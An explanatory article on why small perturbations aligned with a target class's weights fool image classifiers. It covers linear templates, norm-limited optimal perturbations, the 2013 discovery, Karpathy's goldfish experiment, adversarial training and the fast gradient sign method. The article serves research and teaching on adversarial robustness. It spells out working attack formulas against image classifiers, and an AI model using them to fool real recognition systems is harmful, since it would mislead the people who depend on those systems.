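# The linear explanation of adversarial examples: why perturbations aligned with a target class's weights fool classifiers

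## Linear classifiers, class templates and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong, although a person would notice little or no difference. In the familiar case, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a correctly classified photograph, and the classifier then assigns it an unrelated label, often with high confidence. The pattern is called an adversarial perturbation, and the wrong class that the attacker wants is called the target class.

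Researchers still disagree about why adversarial perturbations exist. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the main cause is that neural networks behave almost linearly on inputs with very many dimensions. This linear explanation starts from simple linear classifiers, for which the most damaging change to an image can be worked out by hand, and holds that deep networks fail for the same reason. Other researchers attribute these perturbations to the placement of decision boundaries, real but fragile patterns in the training data, or the way networks store concepts internally.

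### Scores and templates

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) uses colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. In general, an image is a vector x with n entries, or equivalently a point in n-dimensional space.

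A linear classifier has, for each class, a weight vector w of n numbers and one extra number b, the bias. The class's score (or logit) is the dot product of the two vectors plus the bias:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The classifier picks the class with the highest score. The Stanford lecture gives an example with three classes and a four-pixel picture whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The dog weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the dog bias is 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The cat score is −96.8 and the ship score is 60.75 (the slide prints 61.95, which leaves out the ship's bias of −1.2), so the classifier picks dog. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, and it is negative when the classifier is wrong. If the picture does show a dog, the margin is 437.9 − 60.75 = 377.15.

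Scores can be any numbers, so classifiers usually convert them into probabilities with the softmax function, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become probabilities of about 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001. Softmax preserves the order of the scores and depends only on the differences between them, so adding 10 to all three would not change the probabilities.

A class's weight vector has one entry for each entry of the image, so it can be displayed as an image, which Johnson (2022) calls the class's template in his lecture slides at the University of Michigan. Making a pixel brighter raises the class's score where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. Each class has only one template for all its members. Johnson's horse template has two heads, presumably because some of the training horses face left and others face right.

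A class template need not look like anything recognizable. Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, trained a linear classifier on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. His smooth, attractive templates gave an accuracy of 1.6%, while noisier ones reached 3.0%. Both figures are very low by the standards of deep networks, but the difference is a reason not to treat a template as a picture of its class.

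The nearest-centroid classifier is a linear classifier whose template for each class is the average training image m of that class. It assigns a new image x to the class whose average is closest. The squared distance from x to m is ‖x‖² − 2m·x + ‖m‖². Since ‖x‖² is the same for every class, the closest average is the one with the largest m·x − ‖m‖²/2, which is a linear score with weight vector m. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, compared this classifier with ordinary linear classifiers that tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The ordinary classifiers' learned weights looked roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7.

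The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores are equal. For linear scores it is a hyperplane, the flat surface (w₁ − w₂)·x + (b₁ − b₂) = 0, where w₁ and w₂ now stand for the weight vectors of the two classes. The nearest-centroid boundary is halfway between the two class averages, at right angles to the line that joins them. An image's distance from a linear boundary is the margin, the gap between the two scores, divided by the length of w₁ − w₂. A large margin therefore does not guarantee that the image is far from the boundary, since doubling every weight and bias doubles the margin without moving the boundary.

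### Gradients, and networks built from linear pieces

An attacker wants to know how a score would change if a pixel changed slightly. The input gradient is the vector of these rates of change, with i-th entry ∂s/∂xᵢ. In a linear score, xᵢ appears only in the term wᵢxᵢ, so ∂s/∂xᵢ = wᵢ. The input gradient is therefore the weight vector, which is the same for every image. In the four-pixel example, raising the second pixel from 231 to 232 adds 1.3 to the dog score whatever the other pixels are.

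Training a classifier uses the same calculus as attacking it. Karpathy explains that training holds the image fixed and computes how the score depends on each weight, while an attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how the score depends on each pixel. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, does both efficiently.

Deep networks stack linear layers with a simple nonlinear step between them. In many image networks that step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, w·x + b): it passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a network with one hidden layer of such units, whose score is

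s(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

For any given image, some units are active and the rest output zero. As long as no unit switches, the score is the sum of vⱼ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) over the active units, which is a linear function of x whose input gradient is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over those units. When the image moves far enough for a unit to switch, a different linear formula applies, but the score stays continuous. Deeper ReLU networks have the same structure with far more linear pieces. Each class in such a network has a local template, which is valid in one region of image space and may be quite different in the next. How much the template changes over the short distance a perturbation covers can only be determined by measurement.

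### Measuring a small change

"Small" needs a definition, and researchers mostly use one of three norms, which are measures of a vector's size. For the perturbation r = (2, −1, 2):

- the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, 2 + 1 + 2 = 5;
- the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3;
- the L∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest absolute entry, 2.

A limit on the L∞ norm caps how much any single pixel value may change. This suits digital images because their pixel values have limited precision. An ordinary image file stores each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 it cannot record differences smaller than 1/255, or about 0.004. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not respond to a change that stays below this precision at every pixel, because the camera or the file format would have discarded it.

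Tanay and Griffin call the choice of the L∞ norm "reasonable but arbitrary" and prefer the L2 norm. A change to one corner pixel has the same L∞ norm as an equal change to every pixel, but the two are not equally visible. Neither norm measures what people see, so someone has to look at the picture to confirm that a perturbation is imperceptible.

### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that well-chosen tiny changes to an image could alter a network's answer at will. They wrote that one would expect a network that generalises well to new photographs to be stable under tiny changes, since these cannot turn one kind of object into another. Given an image x and a target class l, they sought the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the classifier assigns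 x + r to l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss is low when the network gives class l a high probability, and the constant c controls how heavily large perturbations are penalised. They chose c with a line search and minimised the expression with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients. The result is approximate, so a smaller perturbation may exist.

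The search succeeded on every sample they tried in every network they studied. With AlexNet, the deep network that had transformed image recognition the year before, they altered a random selection of photographs so that the network labelled them ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two brightness steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. Shalizi (2014), in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other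 papers*, concluded that the structure of the perturbation matters as well as its magnitude.

Szegedy and colleagues showed that adversarial perturbations fool linear softmax classifiers on MNIST as well as deep networks. Fooling the linear classifier with the lightest penalty on large weights took an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. A very heavy penalty raised the required distortion to 0.14, but that classifier got 20% of ordinary test digits wrong.

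They then asked whether a perturbation made for one network fools another, an effect now called transfer. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks A and B, which differ in the sizes of their layers, on one half and network C, a copy of A's design, on the other. All three misclassified about 2% of clean test images. The error rates on perturbed test images were:

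| Perturbation | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest that fools A (size about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same, stretched to size 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest size, the perturbations transfer weakly to a network trained on different data, causing an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise of equal size. The same perturbations transfer much better when enlarged, so much of what they exploit is common to networks that have no training images in common.

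### The pockets hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues suggested a possible explanation for why a network can classify new images well even though almost every one has a misclassified image very close to it. Adversarial inputs might occupy low-probability "pockets" of image space, so rare that no test set contains them but so densely spread that every test image has one nearby. They compared these inputs to the rational numbers. A real number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability one, yet there are rationals arbitrarily close to it. They said that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial inputs occur.

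Tanay and Griffin built a classifier that behaves this way. It is meant to separate positive from negative numbers, and it misclassifies only the rational numbers. It classifies randomly drawn numbers perfectly, yet has adversarial examples everywhere. The analogy is therefore logically sound, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Shalizi reacted similarly when a member of his reading group pointed out that errors on a dense subset need not affect the average error rate. He agreed, but wished luck to anyone trying to prove the existence of "a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs".

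The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be literally true of these networks. Their scores are continuous functions of the image, so if a wrong class scores higher than every other class at one point, it also does so throughout some small ball around that point. The rationals contain no such ball. The 2013 results also count against a looser version of the comparison, in which adversarial examples lie in tiny scattered pockets. Stretched perturbations still fooled network A every time, which would be surprising if they had overshot a tiny pocket. Linear classifiers cannot have such pockets, because their flat boundaries divide the image space into a few solid regions, yet perturbations of much the same size fooled the linear classifiers on MNIST.

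Goodfellow and colleagues added that different models often agree on which wrong class to assign. That agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if the errors occurred only at very precise locations, each an accident of one network's training. Karpathy proposed speaking of fooling images as "fooling subspaces", which resemble intervals of the number line more than isolated rational numbers.

Szegedy and colleagues also computed, for each layer of AlexNet, an upper bound on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. The bounds run from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth, and the product of all eight is almost 800,000, so they allow a minute change in the input to become a large change in the output. But as Szegedy and colleagues stressed, large upper bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist. Shalizi was unconvinced for the related reason that the bound describes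 the whole function, while the puzzle concerns the neighbourhood of particular images.

Researchers have since proposed competing explanations for why a classifier responds so strongly to a change that people cannot see. Goodfellow and colleagues built a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, on the assumption that networks are nearly linear, and they took its success as evidence for that assumption. Tanay and Griffin pointed to boundaries that tilt until they lie close to the data.

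## Why adding a class's weights to an image raises that class's score

In a linear classifier, the weights alone determine how much a given change to the image moves each score. An attacker can therefore calculate the most damaging perturbation directly, without the numerical search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. For an image x, the class s that the classifier currently outputs and the target class t have scores fₛ(x) = wₛ·x + bₛ and fₜ(x) = wₜ·x + bₜ.

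### From a higher score to a win

The simplest attack adds a faint copy of the target's template to the image, which replaces x by x + a·wₜ for some small positive number a. The target's new score is

fₜ(x + a·wₜ) = wₜ·x + a(wₜ·wₜ) + bₜ = fₜ(x) + a‖wₜ‖²

because the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared L2 length. Pixel i contributes a times the square of its weight, which is never negative, whether the attack brightens the pixel or darkens it. The image x does not appear in the gain, so the same pattern adds the same amount to the target's score whatever the photograph shows.

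To win, the target also has to overtake class s, whose score moves by a(wₛ·wₜ). The gap fₛ − fₜ therefore shrinks by

a(‖wₜ‖² − wₛ·wₜ)

If the current class's weights wₛ are at right angles to the target's weights wₜ, wₛ·wₜ is zero and adding wₜ to the image leaves the current class's score unchanged. If wₛ·wₜ is positive, the current class's score rises too. It rises more than the target's when wₛ·wₜ is larger than ‖wₜ‖², which can happen only if wₛ is longer than wₜ.

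Adding the ship weights to the four-pixel dog picture from the Stanford lecture leaves the ship score further behind the dog score. The ship weights are 0, 0.25, 0.2 and −0.3, with a squared length of 0.1925, and their dot product with the dog weights (1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0) is 0.745. Adding ten times the ship weights therefore raises the ship score by 1.9 and the dog score by 7.5.

The remedy is to subtract the current class's weights as well. The gap depends on the image only through (wₛ − wₜ)·x, so the direction that closes it fastest per unit of L2 length is wₜ − wₛ. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary between the two classes is

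r = (fₛ(x) − fₜ(x)) (wₜ − wₛ) / ‖wₜ − wₛ‖²

Its length is the image's distance from that boundary, the gap divided by ‖wₜ − wₛ‖₂.

For two templates of equal length at right angles, adding wₜ alone also works, but it takes a perturbation about 1.4 times as long.

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can compute this length for every other class and take the smallest. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) does this before extending the method to deep networks. The nearest boundary need not belong to the runner-up. In the four-pixel example, the cat score is far below the ship score, but the cat boundary is only about 5% further away (149 units of brightness against 142), because the cat weights differ from the dog weights more than the ship weights do. When there are many classes, reaching one particular target is harder, since adding wₜ − wₛ may raise a third class's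 score even more than the target's. The perturbation then has to satisfy one inequality for each rival class.

The classifier's decisions depend only on the differences between templates. Adding the same vector to every class's weights would shift all the scores equally and leave every decision unchanged, but it would change the goldfish weights, and so what we add to the image. Adding a template works best when the templates average to zero, as they roughly do after training with softmax and a penalty on large weights. In that case wₜ is the average of the differences wₜ − wₖ over all classes k, so adding it always raises the target's score relative to the average score, though it may not raise it relative to every other class's score.

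### The best perturbation under each limit

From here on, w stands for the difference wₜ − wₛ, or for the single weight vector of a two-class classifier. The attacker wants to make w·r as large as possible while keeping r small, and the best r depends on the norm used to measure its size.

The dot product w·r equals ‖w‖₂ ‖r‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between w and r. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when r points in the same direction as w, so under an L2 limit of ε, the best perturbation is εw/‖w‖₂, which raises the class's score by ε‖w‖₂.

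Under an L∞ limit, each pixel can change independently by up to ε. Changing pixel i by rᵢ adds wᵢrᵢ to the score. This contribution is at most ε|wᵢ|, reached when rᵢ is ε times the sign of wᵢ. Summed over all pixels, the maximum gain is ε‖w‖₁, which Goodfellow and colleagues write as εmn, where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of dimensions. An L1 limit instead caps the sum of the absolute changes, so the gain is largest when the entire change is made to a single pixel with the largest absolute weight.

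The last column of this table uses w = (2, −1, 2) and a limit of ε = 0.3:

| Limit on r | Best perturbation | Gain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm at most ε | εw/‖w‖₂ | ε‖w‖₂ | (0.2, −0.1, 0.2), gain 0.9 |
| L∞ norm at most ε | ε·sign(w) | ε‖w‖₁ | (0.3, −0.3, 0.3), gain 1.5 |
| L1 norm at most ε | ε on one largest weight, with its sign | ε‖w‖∞ | (0.3, 0, 0), gain 0.6 |

The gains do not rank the three attacks, since a size of 0.3 means something different in each row. In every row, though, the gain is ε times a second norm of the weights, which mathematicians call the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines it as the largest dot product that a vector can have with any vector of size at most 1. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has size

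(score gap) / (dual norm of w)

which for an L∞ attacker means the gap divided by ‖w‖₁.

Any other perturbation r also succeeds against class s if w·r exceeds the gap. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves this for two-class linear classifiers under every norm of this family. An attacker can add any pattern at right angles to w without affecting the result, so the successful perturbations fill all the space on one side of a flat boundary.

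These formulas ignore that pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. The shortest perturbation that gets the four-pixel dog classified as a ship would push three of the four pixels below zero. Under an L∞ limit, each pixel should instead move by ε in the direction given by the sign of its entry in w, or stop at the end of its range if it gets there first. If any pixel stops early, the gain is somewhat less than ε‖w‖₁.

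### Aligned and random perturbations

*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* contains an example small enough to check by hand. The input is (2, −1, 3, −2, 2, 2, 1, −4, 5, 1) and the weights are (−1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1). The classifier has two classes and one score, which it converts into the probability of class 1 using 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The score is −3, so the probability is about 5%.

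Karpathy then adds 0.5 times the weights to the input. Each of the ten entries moves by 0.5 in the direction that raises the score, so the score rises by 5 to 2, and the probability of class 1 rises to 88%. Because every weight is 1 or −1, this perturbation is both a scaled-down copy of the template and the perturbation that raises the score most under an L∞ limit. However, the change is fairly large compared with the input, whose entries have an average absolute value of 2.3.

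A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 entries. If the weights on these entries also all had size 1, the attacker could get the same gain of 5 by moving every entry by 5/12,288, or about 0.0004. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this is about a tenth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. If the result had to be saved in such a file, the attacker could instead change 1,275 of the entries by one step each, which also gains 5. This comparison assumes that the starting score stays at −3 and the weights stay at size 1 as dimensions are added, and neither assumption need hold for a trained classifier.

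Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether each entry moves up or down by 0.0004. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The average effect is zero, and the typical effect (the standard deviation) is 0.0004 × √12,288, or about 0.045. The aligned perturbation changes each entry by the same amount but moves the score √n times as far, which is about 111 times here.

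Random signs of size ε typically move the score by ε‖w‖₂, while signs aligned with the weights move it by ε‖w‖₁, which is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as far. This ratio is √n when all n weights have the same size and smaller when their sizes differ. It falls to 1 when only one weight is non-zero, because a random sign then moves the score as far as an aligned one. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove a matching result for noise drawn uniformly from the L∞ box. They also show that the ratio is about 0.8√n for a weight vector with a random direction, so the advantage depends on the classifier using many pixels but not on it weighting them equally.

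Under the L2 norm, a perturbation aligned with w changes the score about √n times as much as a typical random perturbation of the same length, whatever the weights are. In 12,288 dimensions, a random direction is typically within about half a degree of a right angle to w, so almost none of its length lies along w. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that for linear classifiers with any number of classes, random noise must be longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of order √n. They also show that the factor falls to about √(n/m) if an attacker can choose the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. With a random subspace that has 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation about ten times the minimum length, so even a direction far from the optimal one can be much more effective than random noise.

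The expected dot product between random noise and any fixed weight vector is zero, because the noise's positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. This explains why a classifier can tolerate strong noise and still fail under a much weaker adversarial perturbation. It also led Goodfellow and colleagues to doubt that adding random noise to training images would protect a model, since most noisy copies are no harder to classify than the originals.

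Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography". Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocuous, for example by altering the last digit of each pixel value in a photograph. Someone who knows the pattern can add up the tiny alterations to read the message, while everyone else sees an ordinary photograph. A linear classifier computes its score with the same kind of sum. The score depends only on the part of the image that lies along the weights, so anything at right angles to them has no effect, however prominent it is to a person. In the 12,288-dimensional example, a photograph whose values are all around 0.5 is more than a thousand times as long, in the L2 norm, as the perturbation that adds 5 to the score. Although nobody designed the classifier to read hidden messages, anyone who has its weights can write one.

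### Goldfish weights on ImageNet photographs

Karpathy tried template addition on his linear classifier, which has 12.3 million weights and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. He changed a photograph's label to "goldfish" by adding a fraction of the goldfish weights to the image, without backpropagation. The method worked equally well when he started from random noise.

The best version of the classifier was right 3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, and the correct class was among its top five guesses about 10% of the time. It therefore mislabeled most photographs before anyone attacked them. The experiment shows that an attacker can choose the label, but it provides little evidence about how often an accurate classifier would fail. Karpathy himself wrote that the examples were less impressive than those made with a deep network.

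How much the photograph had to change depended on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that training adds to the loss. The usual setting for deep networks, 0.0005, had almost no effect on this classifier, and Karpathy raised it to 100 before the templates looked like anything other than noise. He compared three strengths:

| Regularisation | Accuracy | Templates | Fooling images |
|---|---|---|---|
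| High | 1.6% | Smooth | Noticeably different from the originals |
| Intermediate | 3.0% | Noisier | Between the two |
| Very low | 2.8% | Noisy | Almost indistinguishable from the originals, with 100% confidence in the wrong class |

Karpathy's intuition was that regularisation shrinks the weights, so an attacker has to change the image more to move the score by a given amount. This cannot be the full explanation, because shrinking all the weights and biases by the same factor does not move the decision boundaries. Shrinking them does lower the classifier's confidence, so some of the 100% confidence in the last row may come from large weights. To make a photograph's predicted label harder to change, regularisation has to change the direction of the weights as well as their length.

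Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explain how regularisation affects the distance between the images and the boundary in a two-class classifier trained with the hinge loss. The loss for an image is 1 − y·f(x) if that number is positive and zero otherwise, where y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The score f(x) is the image's signed distance from the boundary multiplied by ‖w‖. Under strong regularisation, ‖w‖ is tiny, so every score is close to zero and every image has a positive loss. Training can then reduce the total loss only by increasing the average distance between the images and the boundary. Under weak regularisation, ‖w‖ grows until most correctly classified images have zero loss. The few misclassified images then dominate the total, and training will move the boundary close to all the other images to classify those few correctly.

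Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers on each pair of MNIST digits at 81 strengths of regularisation. Training error was lowest with weak regularisation, the images' average distance from the decision boundary was greatest with strong regularisation, and test error was lowest somewhere in between. Karpathy's three accuracies follow the same pattern, although his classifier had 1,000 classes and used a different loss. Making a linear classifier as hard to fool as possible therefore reduces its accuracy.

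### Handwritten 3s and 7s

An accurate linear classifier can fail just as badly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a two-class classifier with the same probability formula as Karpathy's ten-entry example, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits. They then used the sign of each pixel's weight to determine whether raising or lowering that pixel would favour the wrong digit. Shifting every pixel in that direction by ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

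For this classifier, the sign perturbation is the worst one possible within the limit, so the result does not depend on how well an attack algorithm searched. The attack needs only one pattern and its negative for the entire test set, with one pushing 3s towards 7 and the other pushing 7s towards 3. Each image has 784 pixels, so the attack can overcome any score gap up to 0.25 × 784 = 196 times the mean absolute weight, and almost every digit had a smaller gap.

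A change of 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps out of 255, which is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with changes smaller than half the range. People can still read the altered digits easily, so the change should not affect the answer even though it is visible. With the same ε, a linear softmax classifier for all ten digits had an error rate of 99.9% and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 79.3%.

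The worst perturbation has a formula, so a linear classifier can be trained against it directly. This perturbation lowers the score gap of every training image by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training computes the ordinary loss with that amount subtracted from each gap. This resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but the subtraction has little effect on the loss once the gaps are large, whereas the L1 penalty applies however large they are. With more than two classes, the L1 penalty also overestimates the damage an attacker can do, because it treats each score as if the attacker could change it independently, and a single perturbation usually cannot align with every class's weights at once.

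The 99% error rate depends on the particular weights that training found as well as on linearity. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, repeated the experiment with strong L2 regularisation and with the average 3 minus the average 7 as starting weights. The same attack at the same ε caused 59% errors instead of 99%, while errors on clean digits rose from 1.6% to 4%. Both classifiers are linear and have 784 inputs, so neither linearity nor the number of inputs can account for the difference of 40 percentage points.

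Galloway and colleagues also trained classifiers from random starting weights with L1 and L2 penalties of equal strength, and both penalties left about 4% errors on clean digits. The attack caused 64% errors with the L2 penalty and 43% with the L1 penalty. The formula for the gain would suggest this result, since an L∞ attacker gains ε‖w‖₁ and the L1 penalty keeps ‖w‖₁ small. A much heavier L1 penalty reduced the errors to 25%. They nevertheless preferred the L2 penalty and warned against judging a classifier by one attack at one size, because a defence can fit the test too closely.

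They also point out that the sign attack, although the strongest under an L∞ limit, is inefficient because it changes pixels near the edge of the image, where the weights are almost zero, as much as those in the middle. An attack based on the actual weights caused almost the same error rate (58.9% versus 59.1%) with about an eighth less L2 distortion. Whether such a perturbation means anything to a person is a separate dispute, which depends on the angle of the boundary.

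### How large the change has to be

The derivation proves that an attacker can always raise a linear score, and can always make two classes' scores equal if their weights differ, but it does not prove that the required change is small. If a classifier has no biases, an all-black image scores zero for every class, so an attacker can always reach a boundary by blacking out the photograph. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses the formula for the distance to the boundary to show that, in general, the required perturbation is at most as long as the image vector, plus a term for the biases. A perturbation of that length could replace the picture entirely.

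The training data put a tighter limit on the average distance from the images to a linear boundary. For two classes with equally many images, Tanay and Griffin show that this average, with distances for misclassified images counted as negative, is at most half the distance between the two class averages. If the class averages are close together, no accurate linear classifier can keep most images far from its boundary, however it was trained. If they are far apart, the limit doesn't rule out a classifier that only a conspicuous change would fool.

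*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes a simple example in which one class of images shows a single vertical line and the other a single horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount *a* in the vertical images and darker by *a* in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a fixed threshold makes no errors, although it ignores the direction of the line. No other error-free linear classifier is harder to fool on average.

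To fool the classifier, an attacker needs to change every pixel by a. For a 28 × 28 image with a = 0.01, each pixel changes by less than three brightness steps out of 255, and a person would still see the same vertical line. With a = 0.25, each pixel has to change by about 64 steps, even though the weights and the 784 dimensions are the same.

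## The case that deep networks are fooled because they are too linear

When Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, they called a network's output "a highly nonlinear function of its input", and early explanations blamed that nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting. In December 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued the opposite, that networks fail because they are too linear. Their position combines four claims, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the others:

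- Linear behaviour on inputs with many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples.
- Deep networks are close enough to linear to have the same weakness.
- This near-linearity is the primary cause of their vulnerability.
- Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, which is why a perturbation made for one often fools another.

The algebra of linear classifiers supports the claim that linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples, though the weights and the data also determine how large the perturbation has to be. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the change in score can grow in proportion to the number of pixels, even if the limit on the change to each pixel stays the same.

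The linear explanation is appealing largely because it is simple. Softmax regression has no hidden layers, yet on MNIST it can be about as easy to fool as a deep network. Linearity could explain both, without a special explanation for deep networks, although deep networks may still fail for reasons of their own.

Goodfellow's (2016) guest lecture at Berkeley, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, contrasted "excessive linearity" with overfitting. An overfitted model bends its decision boundary around individual training examples and leaves stray patches of the wrong class in between. Those patches fall in places that depend on accidents of training, so they should differ between two networks. An overly linear model has too simple a boundary and gives confident answers far into regions where it had no training data. Two such models could easily make the same mistakes. The transfer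 of adversarial examples between networks therefore counts against overfitting as the explanation, and it was the observation Goodfellow and colleagues most wanted to explain.

### Linear by design

A network learns by passing an error signal backwards through its layers, and each unit multiplies the signal by the slope of its own response. Many older networks used the logistic sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its slope is never more than 0.25, and at z = 6 it is about a hundredth of that. Over ten layers, the slopes alone shrink the signal to a millionth of its size or less. An active ReLU has a slope of exactly 1, so it does not shrink the signal. *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* reports that replacing logistic units with ReLUs made training faster and simpler and also lowered the word error rate.

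Other popular designs have the same property. A maxout unit computes several linear functions of its input and outputs the largest, so its output is piecewise linear. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which processes sequences such as speech, updates its memory largely by addition, which lets the training signal travel back over many time steps without fading. Even sigmoid networks are nearly linear if their designers tune them to keep z close to zero. At z = 0.5, the sigmoid equals 0.622 and its tangent line at zero gives 0.625. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers chose this linearity because it makes networks easier to train.

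They saw a conflict between ease of training and resistance to attack: "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." The linear responses that carry the training signal backwards through a network also carry a perturbation forwards. They hoped that better optimisation methods would eventually train more nonlinear networks. In their attempts with quadratic units, every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack fitted its training data badly. Nonlinear units were not enough by themselves, though, since by 2016 Goodfellow had listed "various non-linear units" among failed defences.

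Deep networks could resist small perturbations, so the argument does not attribute their vulnerability to depth. According to the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer and enough units can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, including one that stays flat around every training image and changes only in the space between classes. A linear score cannot do this, because a linear function that is flat anywhere is flat everywhere. However, ordinary training rewards only correct answers on the training images and does not favour the flat function over a steep one.

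This part of the case shows that individual units are nearly linear, but not that a whole network is. A small change to the input can switch many of a large network's thousands of ReLUs on or off, and each switch changes the input gradient. Goodfellow's Berkeley slides use the phrase "very (piecewise) linear", and a piecewise linear function can still bend a great deal.

### The fast gradient sign method

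If a network is nearly linear around an image, the formula for the best attack on a linear classifier should work on the network too. Let J(x) be the loss that the network incurs on image x with its correct label y, and let g be the gradient of J with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation r, the first-order approximation is

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + g·r

The right-hand side is linear in r, so g now plays the part that the weight vector w plays in a linear classifier. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation that raises this approximate loss most is

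r = ε·sign(g)

and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only a single backpropagation pass, unlike the L-BFGS search of 2013.

With the usual softmax loss, the gradient is closely related to the class templates:

g = Σₖ pₖ(wₖ − w_y)

Here pₖ is the probability that the network gives class k, and wₖ is the input gradient of that class's score, which is its local template. Each rival class contributes to g the difference between its template and the correct one, weighted by its probability. The step therefore does roughly what an attacker does to a linear classifier, adding the most likely rival's template and subtracting the correct class's. When the network is very confident in the correct class, the rivals' probabilities are tiny and so is g, but the step stays the same size because taking the sign discards g's length.

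For a two-class linear classifier, the method gives the worst perturbation exactly. For a linear softmax classifier with ten classes, it gives an approximation, because the probabilities change as the image changes, and this alters the mixture of templates. In a deep network, the templates also change.

### First results

The best-known demonstration used a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet. A perturbation with ε = 0.007 changed the network's classification from panda, with about 60% confidence, to gibbon, with 99%. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, explains that the perturbation was applied to the network's 32-bit input and was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. Saving the altered picture as an ordinary image file would therefore have removed the perturbation. The change meets Goodfellow and colleagues' standard for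 negligible, but the demonstration covers only one image.

Their measurements over whole test sets used larger perturbations:

| Test set and model | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. After preprocessing, its pixel values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, and the perturbation there was about a fifth of that.

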